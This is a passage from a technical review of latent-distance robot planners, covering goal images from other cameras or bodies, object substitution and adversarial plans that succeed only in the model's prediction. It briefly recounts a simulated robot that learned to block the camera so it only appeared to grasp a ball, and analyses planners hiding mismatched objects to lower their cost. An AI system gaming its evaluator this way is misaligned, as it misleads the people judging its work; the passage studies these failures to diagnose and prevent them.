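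Nearer targets may not help here. Sakib and colleagues' method, Graph Anchors, connects the frames of the training data into a graph. It finds the recorded frame that most resembles the goal and aims at a point a few moves ahead on the shortest route there. On Push-T goals 150 steps away, it raised success from 5 to 71 percent. But it finds the matching frame with the same whole-image distance, so if the pictured state never occurred in the data, that frame may have the right arm pose and the wrong object position. Once the frame is within a few moves, or if the graph contains no route to it, the planner aims directly at the goal image again. Sakib and colleagues tested the method only on goals taken from recorded episodes.

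### Putting another object in its place

Suppose the goal photograph shows a red mug on a tray. The red mug is gone, but a blue one is on the table. Let m be the distance added by the empty tray, and b the smaller distance added by a blue mug in the red one's place. Whether moving the blue mug onto the tray reduces the total distance depends on whether the photograph also shows the blue mug.

If the photograph shows it on the table, moving it leaves a gap there, which adds a distance c. The swap pays only if

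b + c < m

A missing blue mug probably changes the image about as much as a missing red one, so c is close to m and the swap doesn't pay. If someone brought in the blue mug after taking the photograph, its presence on the table already adds a distance e, and moving it removes that distance. The swap then pays if

b < m + e

This is much easier to satisfy. With m = e = 10 and b = 3, the total falls from 20 to 3. The most likely substitutes are therefore objects that arrived after the photograph was taken, since using one reduces the total in two ways.

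There seems to be no published test of a latent-distance planner in this situation. Arm dominance may also prevent the swap in practice, since a planner that fails to fetch the right object will have the same trouble with a substitute.

Agents that follow verbal instructions sometimes substitute a similar-looking object for the one requested. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* sorts these agents' mistakes into groups, including one of 90 cases in which the agent can't identify the requested object and chooses one that looks like it. For example, an agent hands over a toy apple because it can't tell which object is real. In another group of 81 cases, the agent resolves incompatible requirements by inventing a compromise, such as a "table area of the tray". These agents interpret language and do not minimize an embedding distance, so their mistakes have a different cause from those of latent-distance planners.

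Substitution can also happen before planning starts. Some robots receive an instruction in words, and an image generator then edits the current camera image to show the desired result. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (Chatterjee, Shrirao et al., 2026) presents an automatic evaluator for these goal images. In one check, a vision-language model identifies the object at the destination and judges whether it is the type named in the instruction. The prompt includes an example in which a sweet potato should be in a pan but the edited image shows corn. Other checks look for a second copy of the moved object and for objects that were not in the original image.

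Their own generator sometimes fails in these ways too. When the instruction was to move a yellow duck hidden in a box, it selected a yellow pepper. In another case it changed only the arm and left the target block in place. A planner can match that goal image perfectly by posing the arm, without moving the block.

Chatterjee and colleagues also measured how much such errors affect the robot's success. They gave images from nine generators to existing goal-conditioned policies in CALVIN, a simulated manipulation benchmark. For two of these policies, the rank correlation between success and how often a generator changed the right object was 0.92 and 0.95, while the strength of the correlation with photorealism was only 0.25 and 0.07. The study tested image generators with learned policies, not latent planners. With a latent planner, the error could also be hard to detect. If the generator draws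 the wrong object, the goal may still be feasible, and the planner can reach it with a residual distance near zero, so checking the residual would not reveal the mistake.

World models can also swap objects. *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robotic world models, shows a predicted video in which shapeless blobs replace the snack package that the robot was holding. This is a prediction error, not the result of a planner's choice.

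### Hiding what does not match

Suppose the photograph shows a bare table, but the table now has a vase on it that is too heavy for the robot to move. The vase covers 10 patches that each add 4 to the distance, for a total of 40. If the robot slides a table-colored board in front of the vase, the board might cover 14 patches that each add 1. The distance would fall from 40 to 14 even though the vase is still on the table.

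Covering the vase with the arm would work less well. Judging by the exchange rates, an arm in the wrong place adds a lot to the distance. If it added 6 to each of 25 patches, the total would be 150. This doesn't apply if the goal photograph already shows the arm at that spot, because the arm then hides the same part of the scene in both images and whatever is behind it doesn't affect the distance.

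A planner can often match the appearance of a grasping goal without grasping the object. In a photograph of a gripper closed around a small ball, the fingers cover much of the ball, so a gripper in front of the ball can look almost the same to a single camera as one holding it. The robot can get in front of the ball just by moving its hand, so a search would find that position easily.

In 2017, a simulated robot learned to match the appearance of its goal under a different objective. *Learning from Human Preferences* describes joint work by OpenAI and DeepMind in which people compared pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to the desired behavior. A network learned to predict their choices, and its output served as the robot's reward. The robot was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to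 be grasping it. OpenAI responded by adding visual cues to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

That system optimized human judgments rather than embedding distance, so it doesn't show how often latent planners do this. The two cases are similar because the evaluator, whether a person or an encoder, relies on an image in which the real grasp and the apparent one look alike. A second camera would usually distinguish them, because a hand that covers the ball from one side rarely covers it from another.

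No known experiment shows a latent planner covering an object to lower its planning cost. In Finn and Levine's example, the arm moved in front of the can by accident, which caused the tracking error.

### Giving objects their own part of the cost

Since the embedding contains the object's position, one remedy is to change what the cost function measures. Using states the planner had visited, Sakib and colleagues trained a replacement that scores the distance from hand to object before contact, and from object to goal afterwards. With it, the planner solved 68 percent of the object episodes that it never solved with the original cost function, but only with exact dynamics. With the learned predictor, success fell back to nearly zero because the predictions did not resolve fine contact.

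*Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes both the cost and the predictor. It starts from V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to the V-JEPA 2 encoder, and adds a module that divides the image features among a small number of slots. Each slot is a vector that describes recurring content, such as an object or the background, and a mask records where that content appears in the image. The vectors stay fixed during planning, so the predictor only has to estimate how the masks will move.

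To score a plan, Wen and colleagues compare each slot's predicted mask with the mask of the same slot in the goal image. The main term is based on optimal transport, which asks how far one mask must move to become the other. In simplified form, it is

Σ over slots k of Σ over patches i, j of π_k(i, j) · ‖x_i − x_j‖²

where π_k(i, j) is the amount of mask k that has to move from patch i to patch j, and x_i and x_j are the patches' positions in the image. A patch-by-patch distance is nearly the same whether a mug is two mug-widths from its target or ten, because the two mugs don't overlap in either case. The transport cost keeps falling as the mug gets closer. Each slot also has its own term, so a small object no longer has to compete within one sum over all the patches. A large mask still has more to move than a small one, which means the arm can still count for more.

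Wen and colleagues tested the planner on 108 simulated robot-arm cases with staged goal images from three cameras. The middle row combines the new predictor with the original V-JEPA 2.1 features and patch-by-patch distance.

| Cases solved | Reach | Pick | Rotate | Place | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 13 of 18 | 19 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 35.2% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 with new predictor | 16 of 18 | 22 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 58.3% |
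| Slot-JEPA | 18 of 18 | 27 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 86.1% |

The two baselines had the advantage of receiving the true target position as guidance until the hand was within 30 cm of it, while Slot-JEPA used only images. Nearly half of the total gain came from the new predictor, and the rest came from switching to masks and the transport cost together, so the table does not measure the effect of slots alone. The largest improvements were in rotating and placing, where getting the arm into position is least likely to be enough.

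Wen and colleagues also report that Slot-JEPA's cost follows physical progress more closely than V-JEPA 2.1's does, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 against 0.35 to 0.53. But they measured progress as the distance between the hand and its goal pose, so the correlations are weak evidence about whether the cost follows the object. The success rates for placing are better evidence.

All of these goals were feasible, and it is unclear how much the slots would help with an infeasible one. If the pictured object is bolted down, its slot contributes the same cost to every plan, so the planner ranks plans by the remaining slots, including the arm's. If the object is missing, the calculation adds a finite penalty for the missing part of the mask instead of flagging the goal as impossible to match. Wen and colleagues also note that one slot may merge several objects or cover only part of one.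 If two mugs share a slot, moving the wrong mug to the pictured place could lower the cost just as well as moving the right one.

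## Goal images from another camera or another body

A goal image taken by another camera or showing another body may depict a feasible state, even though the robot's own camera will never record that image. Some latent distance to the goal then remains even when the robot has completed the task perfectly.

### When the leftover distance misleads

Let e(x) be the embedding of state x as the robot's own camera sees it, x* the state the user wants, and g the embedding of the picture the user supplied. The mismatch is δ = g − e(x*). With a squared distance, the cost of ending in state x splits into three terms:

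‖e(x) − g‖² = ‖e(x) − e(x*)‖² − 2⟨e(x) − e(x*), δ⟩ + ‖δ‖²

The first term is the squared distance the planner would minimize if the goal image came from its own camera. The last term is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Any error in the ranking comes from the middle term, a dot product, which is zero if the mismatch lies only in features the robot's actions don't change. Otherwise the planner ranks a wrong state x above x* whenever 2⟨e(x) − e(x*), δ⟩ is larger than ‖e(x) − e(x*)‖².

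A made-up embedding with two entries shows both cases. The entries are the brightness of the wall and the hand's horizontal position in the image, measured in patches. The user took the photograph in a dimmer room, so the brightness is off by 4, which adds 4² = 16 to the cost of every plan. The user's camera also stood further to one side, so the hand appears at patch 9 in the photograph, while the robot's camera would show the same hand position at patch 7. A plan that puts the hand in the right place therefore costs 16 + 2² = 20, and one that puts it two patches too far along costs 16. The brightness error doesn't affect which plan is cheapest because it adds the same amount to all of them, but the camera shift makes the planner choose the wrong hand position. If the image is 16 patches wide and covers 80 cm of table, the hand ends up 10 cm off.

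Without the dim wall, the cost at the wrong place would be zero. A check on the residual distance would then pass, even though the robot might be about to release a cup over the edge of the table.

### Two camera problems

Camera position can cause two problems for a latent planner. The predictor may predict poorly from the camera's position, even if the goal image comes from the same camera. Or the goal image may come from a different position than the live view, as in the example above.

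V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor is sensitive to camera position, so Assran and colleagues chose the position by hand. The model receives actions as movements along the robot's own axes, but no information about where the camera is. It has to infer the direction of those axes from the image, often without the robot's base in view.

To measure the effect, they placed the camera at several positions around the table, from about 35 to 85 degrees, where 0 is at the robot's base and 90 is to its left. At each position, they recorded 201 steps of random horizontal arm movement. For each pair of successive frames, they used the later frame as the goal and computed the action that V-JEPA 2-AC considered best. They then looked for the 2 × 2 matrix W that best turns the inferred actions A into the real ones B:

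W* = argmin over W of ‖AW − B‖₂

Apart from a scale factor, W* was close to a rotation at every camera position. The model's estimate of the movement was roughly right but rotated by an angle that changed almost linearly with the camera's position. The average error was about 1.6 cm for movements of about 5 cm.

Because both frames of each pair came from the same camera, the experiment tests only the predictor. Replanning can correct much of the predictor's error, because a small step that points θ degrees away from the target still reduces the distance to it by about cos θ times the step's length. At 30 degrees that is 87 percent, and the hand keeps approaching as long as θ stays below 90. This fits the reaching runs, in which the distance fell at every step, though by less than it could have. A goal image from another camera changes the position at which the latent distance is smallest,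 so replanning would bring the hand closer to the wrong position.

Assran and colleagues point out that a robot could calibrate itself by making random movements, computing W* and rotating its planned actions accordingly, but they didn't do this in their experiments. This calibration would correct the predictor's directional errors but not the mismatch caused by a goal image from another viewpoint.

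Training on more varied views is not an easy fix either. Assran and colleagues used recordings from the left-hand camera only, because adding the right-hand views without indicating which camera each view came from made performance worse. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (2025) gives learned robot policies this information and reports that it makes them more robust to viewpoint changes. A latent planner could presumably use the same input to improve its predictions, but it would still have to convert the goal image to its own viewpoint.

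*ROCKET-2* (2025) addresses goals from another viewpoint, but with a learned policy instead of a latent-distance planner. The user marks the target object in their own camera view, and the agent has to find that object in its own view using landmarks visible in both. To support this, the agent is also trained to predict where the target's center lies in its own image and whether something hides the target. Because the mark identifies one object, the agent doesn't need to reproduce the rest of the user's image.

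### Adding a wrist camera

A recent latent planner includes a test with a displaced camera. Nilavadi, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *DUET-DINO*, combine a fixed camera beside the table with one on the robot's wrist. A frozen DINOv3 encoder (a successor to DINOv2) turns each image into patch embeddings. Attention layers let each view draw on the other, and a separate predictor for each view then estimates how it will change. The user supplies a goal image for both cameras. For candidate plan i, the cost is

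J_i = (ℓ_i,side + ℓ_i,wrist) / (ℓ_side + ℓ_wrist)₀

where each ℓ is the L1 distance between a predicted embedding and its goal, and the subscript 0 marks the predicted result of a null action over the same horizon. A value of 1 means that the plan should end no closer to the goal than doing nothing would. That could serve as a stopping rule, but the planner doesn't use it as one.

All candidates share the divisor, so it doesn't change their order. It does affect the search in another way, because this version of CEM gives the better candidates more weight when it refits its distribution, in proportion to exp(−J). If two candidates have raw distances of 50 and 60 and doing nothing has 100, the better one gets about 11 percent more weight. Now let a goal image from the wrong camera add 400 to all three distances. The costs become 0.90 and 0.92, and the advantage shrinks to 2 percent. A constant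 mismatch therefore leaves the ranking alone but makes this particular search less selective. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes no further scaling of J.)

In the main simulated tests, the hand had to come within 5 cm of the goal position in 100 steps. For "angled reach" it also had to match the goal orientation to within 12 degrees. The last column comes from a separate test of 30 runs with a banana as the target. In that test, Nilavadi and colleagues moved the side camera by up to 20 cm horizontally and 10 cm vertically and turned it by up to 11.5 degrees about each axis.

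| Success rate (%), DINOv3 encoder | Reach | Angled reach | Banana, side camera moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side camera only | 18 | 25 | 0 |
| Wrist camera only | 79 | 62.5 | not reported |
| Both, separate predictors | 78 | 55 | 66.7 |
| DUET-DINO | 92 | 72.5 | 66.7 |

Moving the side camera doesn't change the wrist view or its goal image, because the wrist camera moves with the hand. The wrist-view half of the planning objective is therefore still minimized at the right pose. With the side camera moved, the two-view planners scored the same whether or not their predictors were linked, so the robustness seems to come from having a wrist view, not from linking the two predictors.

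The zero for the side camera is weaker evidence than it seems, because the banana may have been too hard for the side-view planners even with the camera in its normal place. There, they succeeded mainly on objects near the hand's starting position, such as a mug and a yogurt cup. Nilavadi and colleagues also don't state whether they took the goal images before or after moving the camera. The test combines both camera problems if they took the images before the move, but it tests only the predictor if they took them afterward.

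On a real arm, DUET-DINO succeeded in only 26.7 percent of 30 angled-reach runs, partly because the search had to be much smaller to run fast enough. A safety check separate from the latent cost rejected actions that would cause a collision or bring the arm into a configuration it could not move out of smoothly, and ended the run after three unsafe proposals in a row. A check like this would also limit what a planner can hit when a shifted goal image sends the hand to the wrong place.

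### Goal images with a human arm

A different body causes the same pair of problems as a different camera: the predictor may not recognize the new arm, and the goal image may show an arm that the robot doesn't have. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Know Thyself*, studied both with a planner that predicts images instead of embeddings. They calculated which pixels belong to the robot from its joint sensors, its 3D model and the calibrated camera, and then split the cost into a part for the robot and a part for everything else:

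C = λ‖r̂ − r_g‖ + ‖ô_w − o_w,g‖

Here r̂ is the robot's predicted state, r_g is its state in the goal, and ô_w and o_w,g are the predicted and goal images without the body's pixels. Setting λ to zero makes the planner ignore the body in the goal image.

Hu and colleagues filmed five pushes by a human hand, used the last frame of each video as the goal image, and manually masked out the arm. The planner reached all five goals with the body-masking cost and none with an ordinary pixel cost. Five goals is a small sample, but their other experiments support the same conclusion.

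In most of those, the goal image showed the object in place and no robot. An ordinary pixel cost then penalizes the arm wherever it stands out against the background. The planner can lower that penalty by moving the arm out of view, and the arm did tend to retract toward its base. In a simulation with exact dynamics, planning with the pixel cost moved the object to within 1 cm of its target in 16 percent of 100 pushing tasks, compared with 95 percent for the body-masking cost. The pixel-cost planner again chose actions that moved the robot out of the scene. In terms of the three-part formula, the mismatch was almost entirely in where the arm appeared, which the robot controls. Retracting the arm does little damage, but it does not accomplish the task.

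Hu and colleagues also trained their predictors on one small arm, a WidowX200, and then used them on two other arms without further training. They varied the predictor and the cost separately. The body-masking predictor models only the scene outside the arm and gets the arm's motion from its known geometry.

| Predictor | Cost | Pushes with simulated Fetch arm | Pushes with real Franka arm |
|---|---|---|---|
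| Ordinary | Pixel | 0 of 20 | 0 of 30 |
| Body-masking | Pixel | 0 of 20 | 0 of 30 |
| Ordinary | Body-masking | 12 of 20 | 6 of 30 |
| Body-masking | Body-masking | 18 of 20 | 22 of 30 |

A better predictor did not help while the planning cost still included the arm. Once the cost excluded the arm, a better predictor helped considerably, especially on the real robot. The ordinary predictor tended to draw the old arm over the new one. When Hu and colleagues changed only the training arm's color in simulation, from gray to red, it predicted that nothing would move.

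Hu and colleagues foresaw that a planner that ignores the robot's body could lower its cost by hiding a misplaced object behind the gripper, because the mask removes those pixels and the mismatch with them. They didn't see this in practice, because the true solution has an even lower cost and CEM was strong enough to find it. Adding a second camera view, which makes objects harder to hide, raised success at picking and placing with the Fetch arm from 8 to 14 of 20 trials.

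Their explanation depends on the goal being feasible. A misplaced cup creates a mismatch in two places, where it stands and where it should stand. If each adds 10 to the cost, putting the cup in place lowers the total from 20 to 0, while hiding one of the two spots behind the arm lowers it only to 10. If the cup is glued down, the planner can't reach 0, and hiding a spot becomes the best plan. Under a whole-image distance, the penalty for a misplaced arm discourages this. The body-masking cost removes that penalty, so although it is better than the ordinary cost for feasible goals, it may be worse for infeasible ones. No one appears to have run that comparison.

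It is also unclear how well the method works on embeddings. Hu and colleagues expected other cost functions to benefit from separating body and scene. But because patch embeddings depend on each other, deleting the arm's patches may leave traces of the arm in the remaining embeddings.

Newer planners learn from several bodies at once. *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) describes one for mobile robots, trained on more than 60 hours of recordings from six robot platforms. The planner merges each image's patches into a single vector and scores a plan by how similar its last predicted vector is to the goal's. The evaluation uses 1,316 held-out trajectories from the same collection. When start and goal come from one such trajectory, the same robot recorded both, so a good score would show that the predictor can handle several bodies. A test like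 Hu and colleagues' would instead give one robot a goal image produced by another robot or a person. It is an open question how well current latent planners would do on such a test.

### A target position instead of a picture

A goal that contained no camera view and no body would avoid the mismatch. The point-cloud planner of Oberweger and colleagues comes close, because its goals can be coordinates for the cube, which are the same whether a robot or a person moves it there. But the planner still compares whole embeddings, so the network that turns coordinates into a goal embedding has to fill in the arm's pose. If that network isn't also given the current embedding, it averages over the possible poses.

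Their appendix derives this average and explains why it may be unattainable. Training minimizes the squared error between the network's output and the real embedding z. If the network sees only the coordinates c, the function with the lowest expected squared error is the conditional mean:

m*(c) = E[z | c]

Embeddings of real scenes form a thin, curved set in a 192-dimensional space, and the average of several points on that set generally lies off it. Adding the current embedding z_t as a second input changes the average to E[z | c, z_t], which is taken only over scenes that could follow from the current one.

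An average that lies off the set need not be harmful. Suppose the arm's pose is represented by a point on a circle of radius 1, and half the recorded scenes have the arm at (1, 0) and half at (−1, 0). Their average is (0, 0), which is at distance 1 from every point on the circle, so every arm pose gets the same penalty and only the cube's position affects the ranking. If three quarters of the scenes have the arm at (1, 0), the average moves to (0.5, 0), and the pose at (1, 0) gets the lowest penalty even where it makes the cube harder to place.

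This may be why leaving out the current embedding made one of their models score about 10 percentage points lower on the cube task but barely affected the other. On Push-T, Reacher and TwoRoom, where the coordinates determine the position of everything that moves, the simple network without the current embedding did about as well as a real scan of the goal.

With the current embedding included, the method also worked for goals outside the recorded ones. All cube goals in the training data lay on the table, but Oberweger and colleagues tested target positions in the air, up to 32 cm high, with the cube already in the gripper. Over 795 runs, the cube's median closest distance to the target was 0.68 cm, compared with 0.67 cm when the planner received a simulated scan of the finished scene. In 35 of these runs, the target lay outside the sensor's field of view, so the goal scan did not include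 the cube. When given this scan, the planner still brought the cube within 4 cm of the target in 89 percent of those runs, presumably by matching the visible part of the arm that held it.

Specifying the goal as coordinates does not entirely remove the camera problem. Oberweger and colleagues express the target relative to the sensor, so if the sensor moves and nobody recalibrates it, the same coordinates refer to a different place on the table. The planner would carry the cube there and, as with the shifted photograph, could end with a residual distance near zero.

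## Plans that reach the goal only in the model's prediction

A faulty predictor, like a mismatched goal image, can make a small residual distance misleading, because the planner scores each plan by where the model predicts it will end. An adversarial plan is one that the world model predicts will reach the goal but that fails when the robot carries it out. The term comes from image recognition, where optimizing an image until a classifier is confident that it shows a cat can produce a mosaic that no person would recognize as a cat. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, point out that planning is a similar optimization, with actions in place of pixels and predicted distance to the goal in place of the classifier's score.

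### Why search selects for error

The predicted cost of a plan can be written as its true cost plus an error:

C(a) = C_true(a) + ε(a)

A plan's true distance is the distance from the goal's embedding to the embedding of the state where the plan really ends. The search ranks plans by predicted distance, which is the true distance plus an error. A plan can therefore score well because its true distance is small or because its error is strongly negative, and the search can't tell which. The more plans it compares, the larger the underestimates it will find, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse. An error that is the same for every plan doesn't matter because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

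Jia and colleagues estimate that the best-scoring of N plans looks better than it is by about σ√(2 log N), where σ is the standard deviation of the plans' errors. This assumes that the plans are about equally good in reality and that their errors are independent and normally distributed.

Suppose a goal is infeasible, every plan has a true cost of 1 or slightly more, and σ is 0.2. The lowest of 9,000 draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.8 standard deviations below the mean, so the winning plan has a predicted cost of about 1 − 3.8 × 0.2 = 0.24. (The formula gives 4.3 instead of 3.8 because it is only accurate for very large N.) With 300 candidates the predicted cost would be about 0.42, and with 36,000 about 0.17. A rule that lets the robot act whenever the predicted cost is below 0.3 would therefore block the winning plan from a search of 300 candidates but allow the one from a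 search of 9,000.

If the goal is feasible and one further candidate has a true cost of 0 and the same kind of error, its predicted cost is below the lowest among the 9,000 others almost nine times in ten. No such candidate exists when the goal is infeasible, so every plan that the model predicts will reach the goal is adversarial.

Prediction errors can also make a robot move when an exact model would keep it still. Suppose the null action has a true cost of 1 and no other plan has a lower true cost. With an exact model, the planner can't lower the cost by moving. With an inexact model, it compares the null action with thousands of plans, some of which have predicted costs far below their true costs. The null action's predicted cost probably stays near 1, since an unchanged scene is easy to predict, so the planner chooses one of the underestimated plans instead.

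The figure of 0.24 only illustrates the effect, because real errors are not independent. Similar action sequences have similar errors, so 9,000 candidates amount to fewer independent draws. But CEM samples more and more densely around the candidates that scored well, so it can concentrate on a region where the model underestimates the distance to the goal.

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove a bound that doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed. Let G be the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the candidates, â the plan the planner picks, and a* the plan with the lowest true cost. Then

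C_true(â) ≤ C(â) + G ≤ C(a*) + G ≤ C_true(a*) + 2G

The first and last steps follow from the definition of G, and the middle step holds because the planner picked â over a*. The bound also holds for infeasible goals. If G is small, the robot ends almost as close to the goal as any candidate could bring it.

However, a low prediction error on recorded data does not make G small, because training lowers an average error and G is a maximum. Candidate plans also lead to states outside the data, and You and colleagues show that a predictor can be exact on every recorded transition and still be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, since an overestimate matters only if it makes the planner reject a good plan.

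### Predicted and real costs compared

In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe a failed decision made using LeWM on the Cube task. They restored the simulator to the moment of that decision and executed another candidate from the same search.

| | Predicted cost | Cost of the real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that the planner chose, which failed | 2.87 | 227.16 |
| Alternative, which succeeded | 55.00 | 81.32 |

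The encoder ranked the two real outcomes correctly, so the error was in the prediction. In another of the paper's cases, the encoder gave a cube 10 cm from its target a lower cost than a cube 1.5 cm away, so the planner would have chosen the worse outcome even with a perfect predictor.

Jia and colleagues found the same kind of prediction error across a whole benchmark. On 112 Metaworld tasks with DINO-WM, CEM's lowest-cost candidate failed 68 times, and in all 68 cases the real outcome had a higher cost than the model had predicted, by a median factor of 2.3. They also measured how well the cost separates successful plans from failed ones, using AUROC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC was 0.94 for costs computed from real outcomes and 0.54 for costs computed from predicted ones. A search four times as large lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 tasks,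 but the number of tasks solved went from 45 to 43.

The plans with the lowest predicted cost may overlap little with those with the lowest real cost. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, took 300 candidate plans from the last round of LeWM's search and picked the best 30 by each measure. Depending on the task, the two sets shared between 2.6 and 4.1 plans on average, while two random sets of 30 would share 3. Candidates from the last round are probably very similar and therefore hard to rank, but the search settles on its plan in this round.

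Some failures occur because the search sampled no plan that reaches the goal, not because the planner chose an adversarial one. *IMWM* (2026) reports such failures in planners with exact dynamics, and most of the Push-T failures that Jia and colleagues examined were of this kind.

The model can misrank plans in a larger share of failures when the goal is harder to reach. When Jia and colleagues doubled the distance to the goal on Push-T, the share of DINO-WM's failures in which the model scored a failing candidate better than the known solution rose from 3 of 20 to 13 of 25. For JEPA-WM, the share was only 1 of 19 at the longer distance. These goals were still feasible, so the result is only weak evidence about impossible ones.

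### When a longer search makes the plan worse

Planners normally execute only the final plan from their search. Tian and colleagues executed the plan from every round of CEM, each time from the same starting state. On 148 problems from the Wall task with DINO-WM, success peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 percent after 30 rounds, the usual budget, and to 28 percent after 60. After round 11, the predicted cost kept falling while the true cost rose.

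On all 61 Wall problems where a failing final plan could be compared with a working plan from an earlier round, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost. A further test executed 50 candidates from single rounds to measure how much of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. The average fell from 85 percent at round 10 to 44 percent at round 20, when the search was choosing mostly on model error.

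From these runs, Tian and colleagues compute an adversarial rate, which is the share of problems that the final plan fails, out of those that the plan solved after at least one round. They measured it for CEM and for MPPI (model predictive path integral control), a search that averages its candidates and gives more weight to the better-scoring ones. The table gives the rate for thirteen combinations, with the two counts used to compute it.

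| Task and world model | Adversarial rate with CEM | Adversarial rate with MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | 52% (64 of 122) | 68% (75 of 111) |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | 14% (15 of 104) | 32% (35 of 110) |
| Reacher, LeWM | 47% (64 of 137) | not tested |
| Cube, LeWM | 16% (25 of 152) | 17% (25 of 151) |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | 7% (12 of 165) | 7% (13 of 185) |
| Push-T, LeWM | 8% (15 of 178) | not tested |
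| Push-T, JEPA-WM | 6% (3 of 48) | not tested |
| Push-T, DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 46) | not tested |
| PointMaze, DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 50) | not tested |

Faulty data caused much of the two highest rates. In DINO-WM's released recordings for Wall, the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both, and its validation loss didn't reveal the problem. If the goal is 20 units away, actions adding up to 10 take the agent there, but the model predicts a position only halfway, so the search finds plans with actions that are too large. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, CEM's adversarial rate fell from 52 to 5 percent and its success rate rose from 39 to 82 percent. This error doesn't explain the rates on Reacher and Cube, which come from different tasks and a different model.

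Jia and colleagues classed 19 of 25 Wall failures as search failures, meaning that a known solution had a lower predicted cost than the final candidates. The model may also have underestimated the cost of the plan that CEM chose, so a failure can involve both search and model error. Their count therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with these results.

The adversarial rate counts only problems for which the search had found a working plan, so it excludes impossible goals, which never have one.

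### Limits on actions and novelty scores

Keeping every sampled action within the range of the training data lowered CEM's adversarial rate on Wall from 52 to 37 percent. On Cube, where only 3 percent of actions had been out of range, the rate stayed at 16 percent and success fell from 64 to 61 percent. The adversarial plans on Cube combine in-range actions into sequences that the model mispredicts, and limits on single actions can't rule those out.

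A planner could also reject plans whose predicted states look unlike the training data. Tian and colleagues tested several such novelty scores on problems that CEM had solved in an earlier round, to see how well they separated later plans that failed from those that still worked. The best AUROC was 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube, compared with 0.51 and 0.55 for the predicted cost. The predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image is for all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall and for 95 percent of those on Cube. The search had optimized the prediction to resemble the goal, which was an ordinary scene.

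An earlier planner did benefit from a novelty score. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, built it on DINO-WM. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the embeddings of the training images. It reconstructs unfamiliar embeddings poorly, so they added the reconstruction error of every predicted state to the cost:

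C(a) = ‖ẑ_H − g‖² + w Σ_t ‖ẑ_t − rec(ẑ_t)‖²

Here rec(ẑ_t) is the reconstruction and w is a weight. In Jing and Boularias's version, the squared distances are averages over the entries. The planner had to push granules, push a rope and move a cloth into a goal arrangement. They measured the remaining error by the Chamfer distance, which compares two sets of points. The error fell from 0.39 to 0.36 for the granules, from 1.39 to 1.01 for the rope, and from 9.2 to 5.4 for the cloth.

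The evidence is limited to five scenes per task, and the reported results use the best penalty weight tried for each task. With the granules, a weight of 0.125 did worse than no penalty. The training data was also deliberately small, so plans probably went outside it more often than in the tests on Wall and Cube.

The two findings can both hold. A penalty during the search only has to make bad candidates score somewhat worse than good ones, whereas a detector has to identify individual bad plans after the search has optimized them. The later result is still a reason not to rely on novelty scores as a safeguard. For impossible goals, the usefulness of these scores probably depends on the goal image. If the image shows a cup hanging in mid-air, a predicted state that resembles it may look unfamiliar, but if it shows a puck on a table from which the robot has already swept it, the predicted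 state looks completely normal.

### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues' own remedy checks whether a plan's actions fit the movement the model predicts for them. They train a small network, q, to estimate the action between two successive embeddings. During planning, q estimates the actions from the predicted states, and the planner compares these estimates with the planned actions.

These world models predict one state per block of five actions, and many blocks connect the same two states. Moving one unit five times can end in the same place as moving five units once and then waiting. The two states therefore reveal only the sum of the actions. On TwoRoom, a network trained to recover the sum explained 96 percent of its variation, while a network trained to recover the single actions did no better than guessing their average. The check therefore compares sums:

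m(a) = (1/H) Σ_t ‖q(ẑ_t, ẑ_{t+1}) − sum(a_t)‖²

where a_t is block t and H the number of blocks. The planner then minimizes C(a) + λ m(a). It resets λ in every round so that one standard deviation of mismatch among the candidates counts β times as much as one standard deviation of predicted cost. Tian and colleagues chose β between 0.25 and 2 on separate problems.

For example, suppose a block of oversized actions in a Wall plan adds up to 10, but the two predicted states differ only as much as the training data would show for a sum of 6. The network therefore estimates a sum of 6, and the mismatch adds (10 − 6)² = 16 to the block's penalty. The penalty only has to raise an adversarial plan's cost by more than the model underestimates it relative to a working plan's, so it can help even if it doesn't identify adversarial plans reliably.

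| Success without replanning (%) | Search alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall, CEM | 39 | 76 |
| LeWM, Cube, CEM | 64 | 79 |
| LeWM, Reacher, CEM | 37 | 41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, MPPI | 56 | 94 |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T, CEM | 67 | 52 |

The check adds at most 3.1 percent to planning time in the two setups where Tian and colleagues timed it, and it doesn't require retraining the world model. On Wall it lowered CEM's adversarial rate from 52 to 10 percent. Stopping the search at its best round instead gave a rate of 56 percent, and penalizing disagreement among five predictors gave 61 percent. The gain was small on Reacher, where joint torques don't simply add up within a block. On Push-T, where few plans were adversarial without the check, success fell. Tian and colleagues recommend measuring the adversarial rate first and leaving planners with a low rate unchanged.

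With replanning, CEM's success rate rose from 70 to 81 percent on Cube, but only from 88 to 89 percent on Wall. The standard replanning setup on Wall stops each search after ten rounds, before the plans get worse, and the agent can recover with its second plan.

### A second measure of the goal

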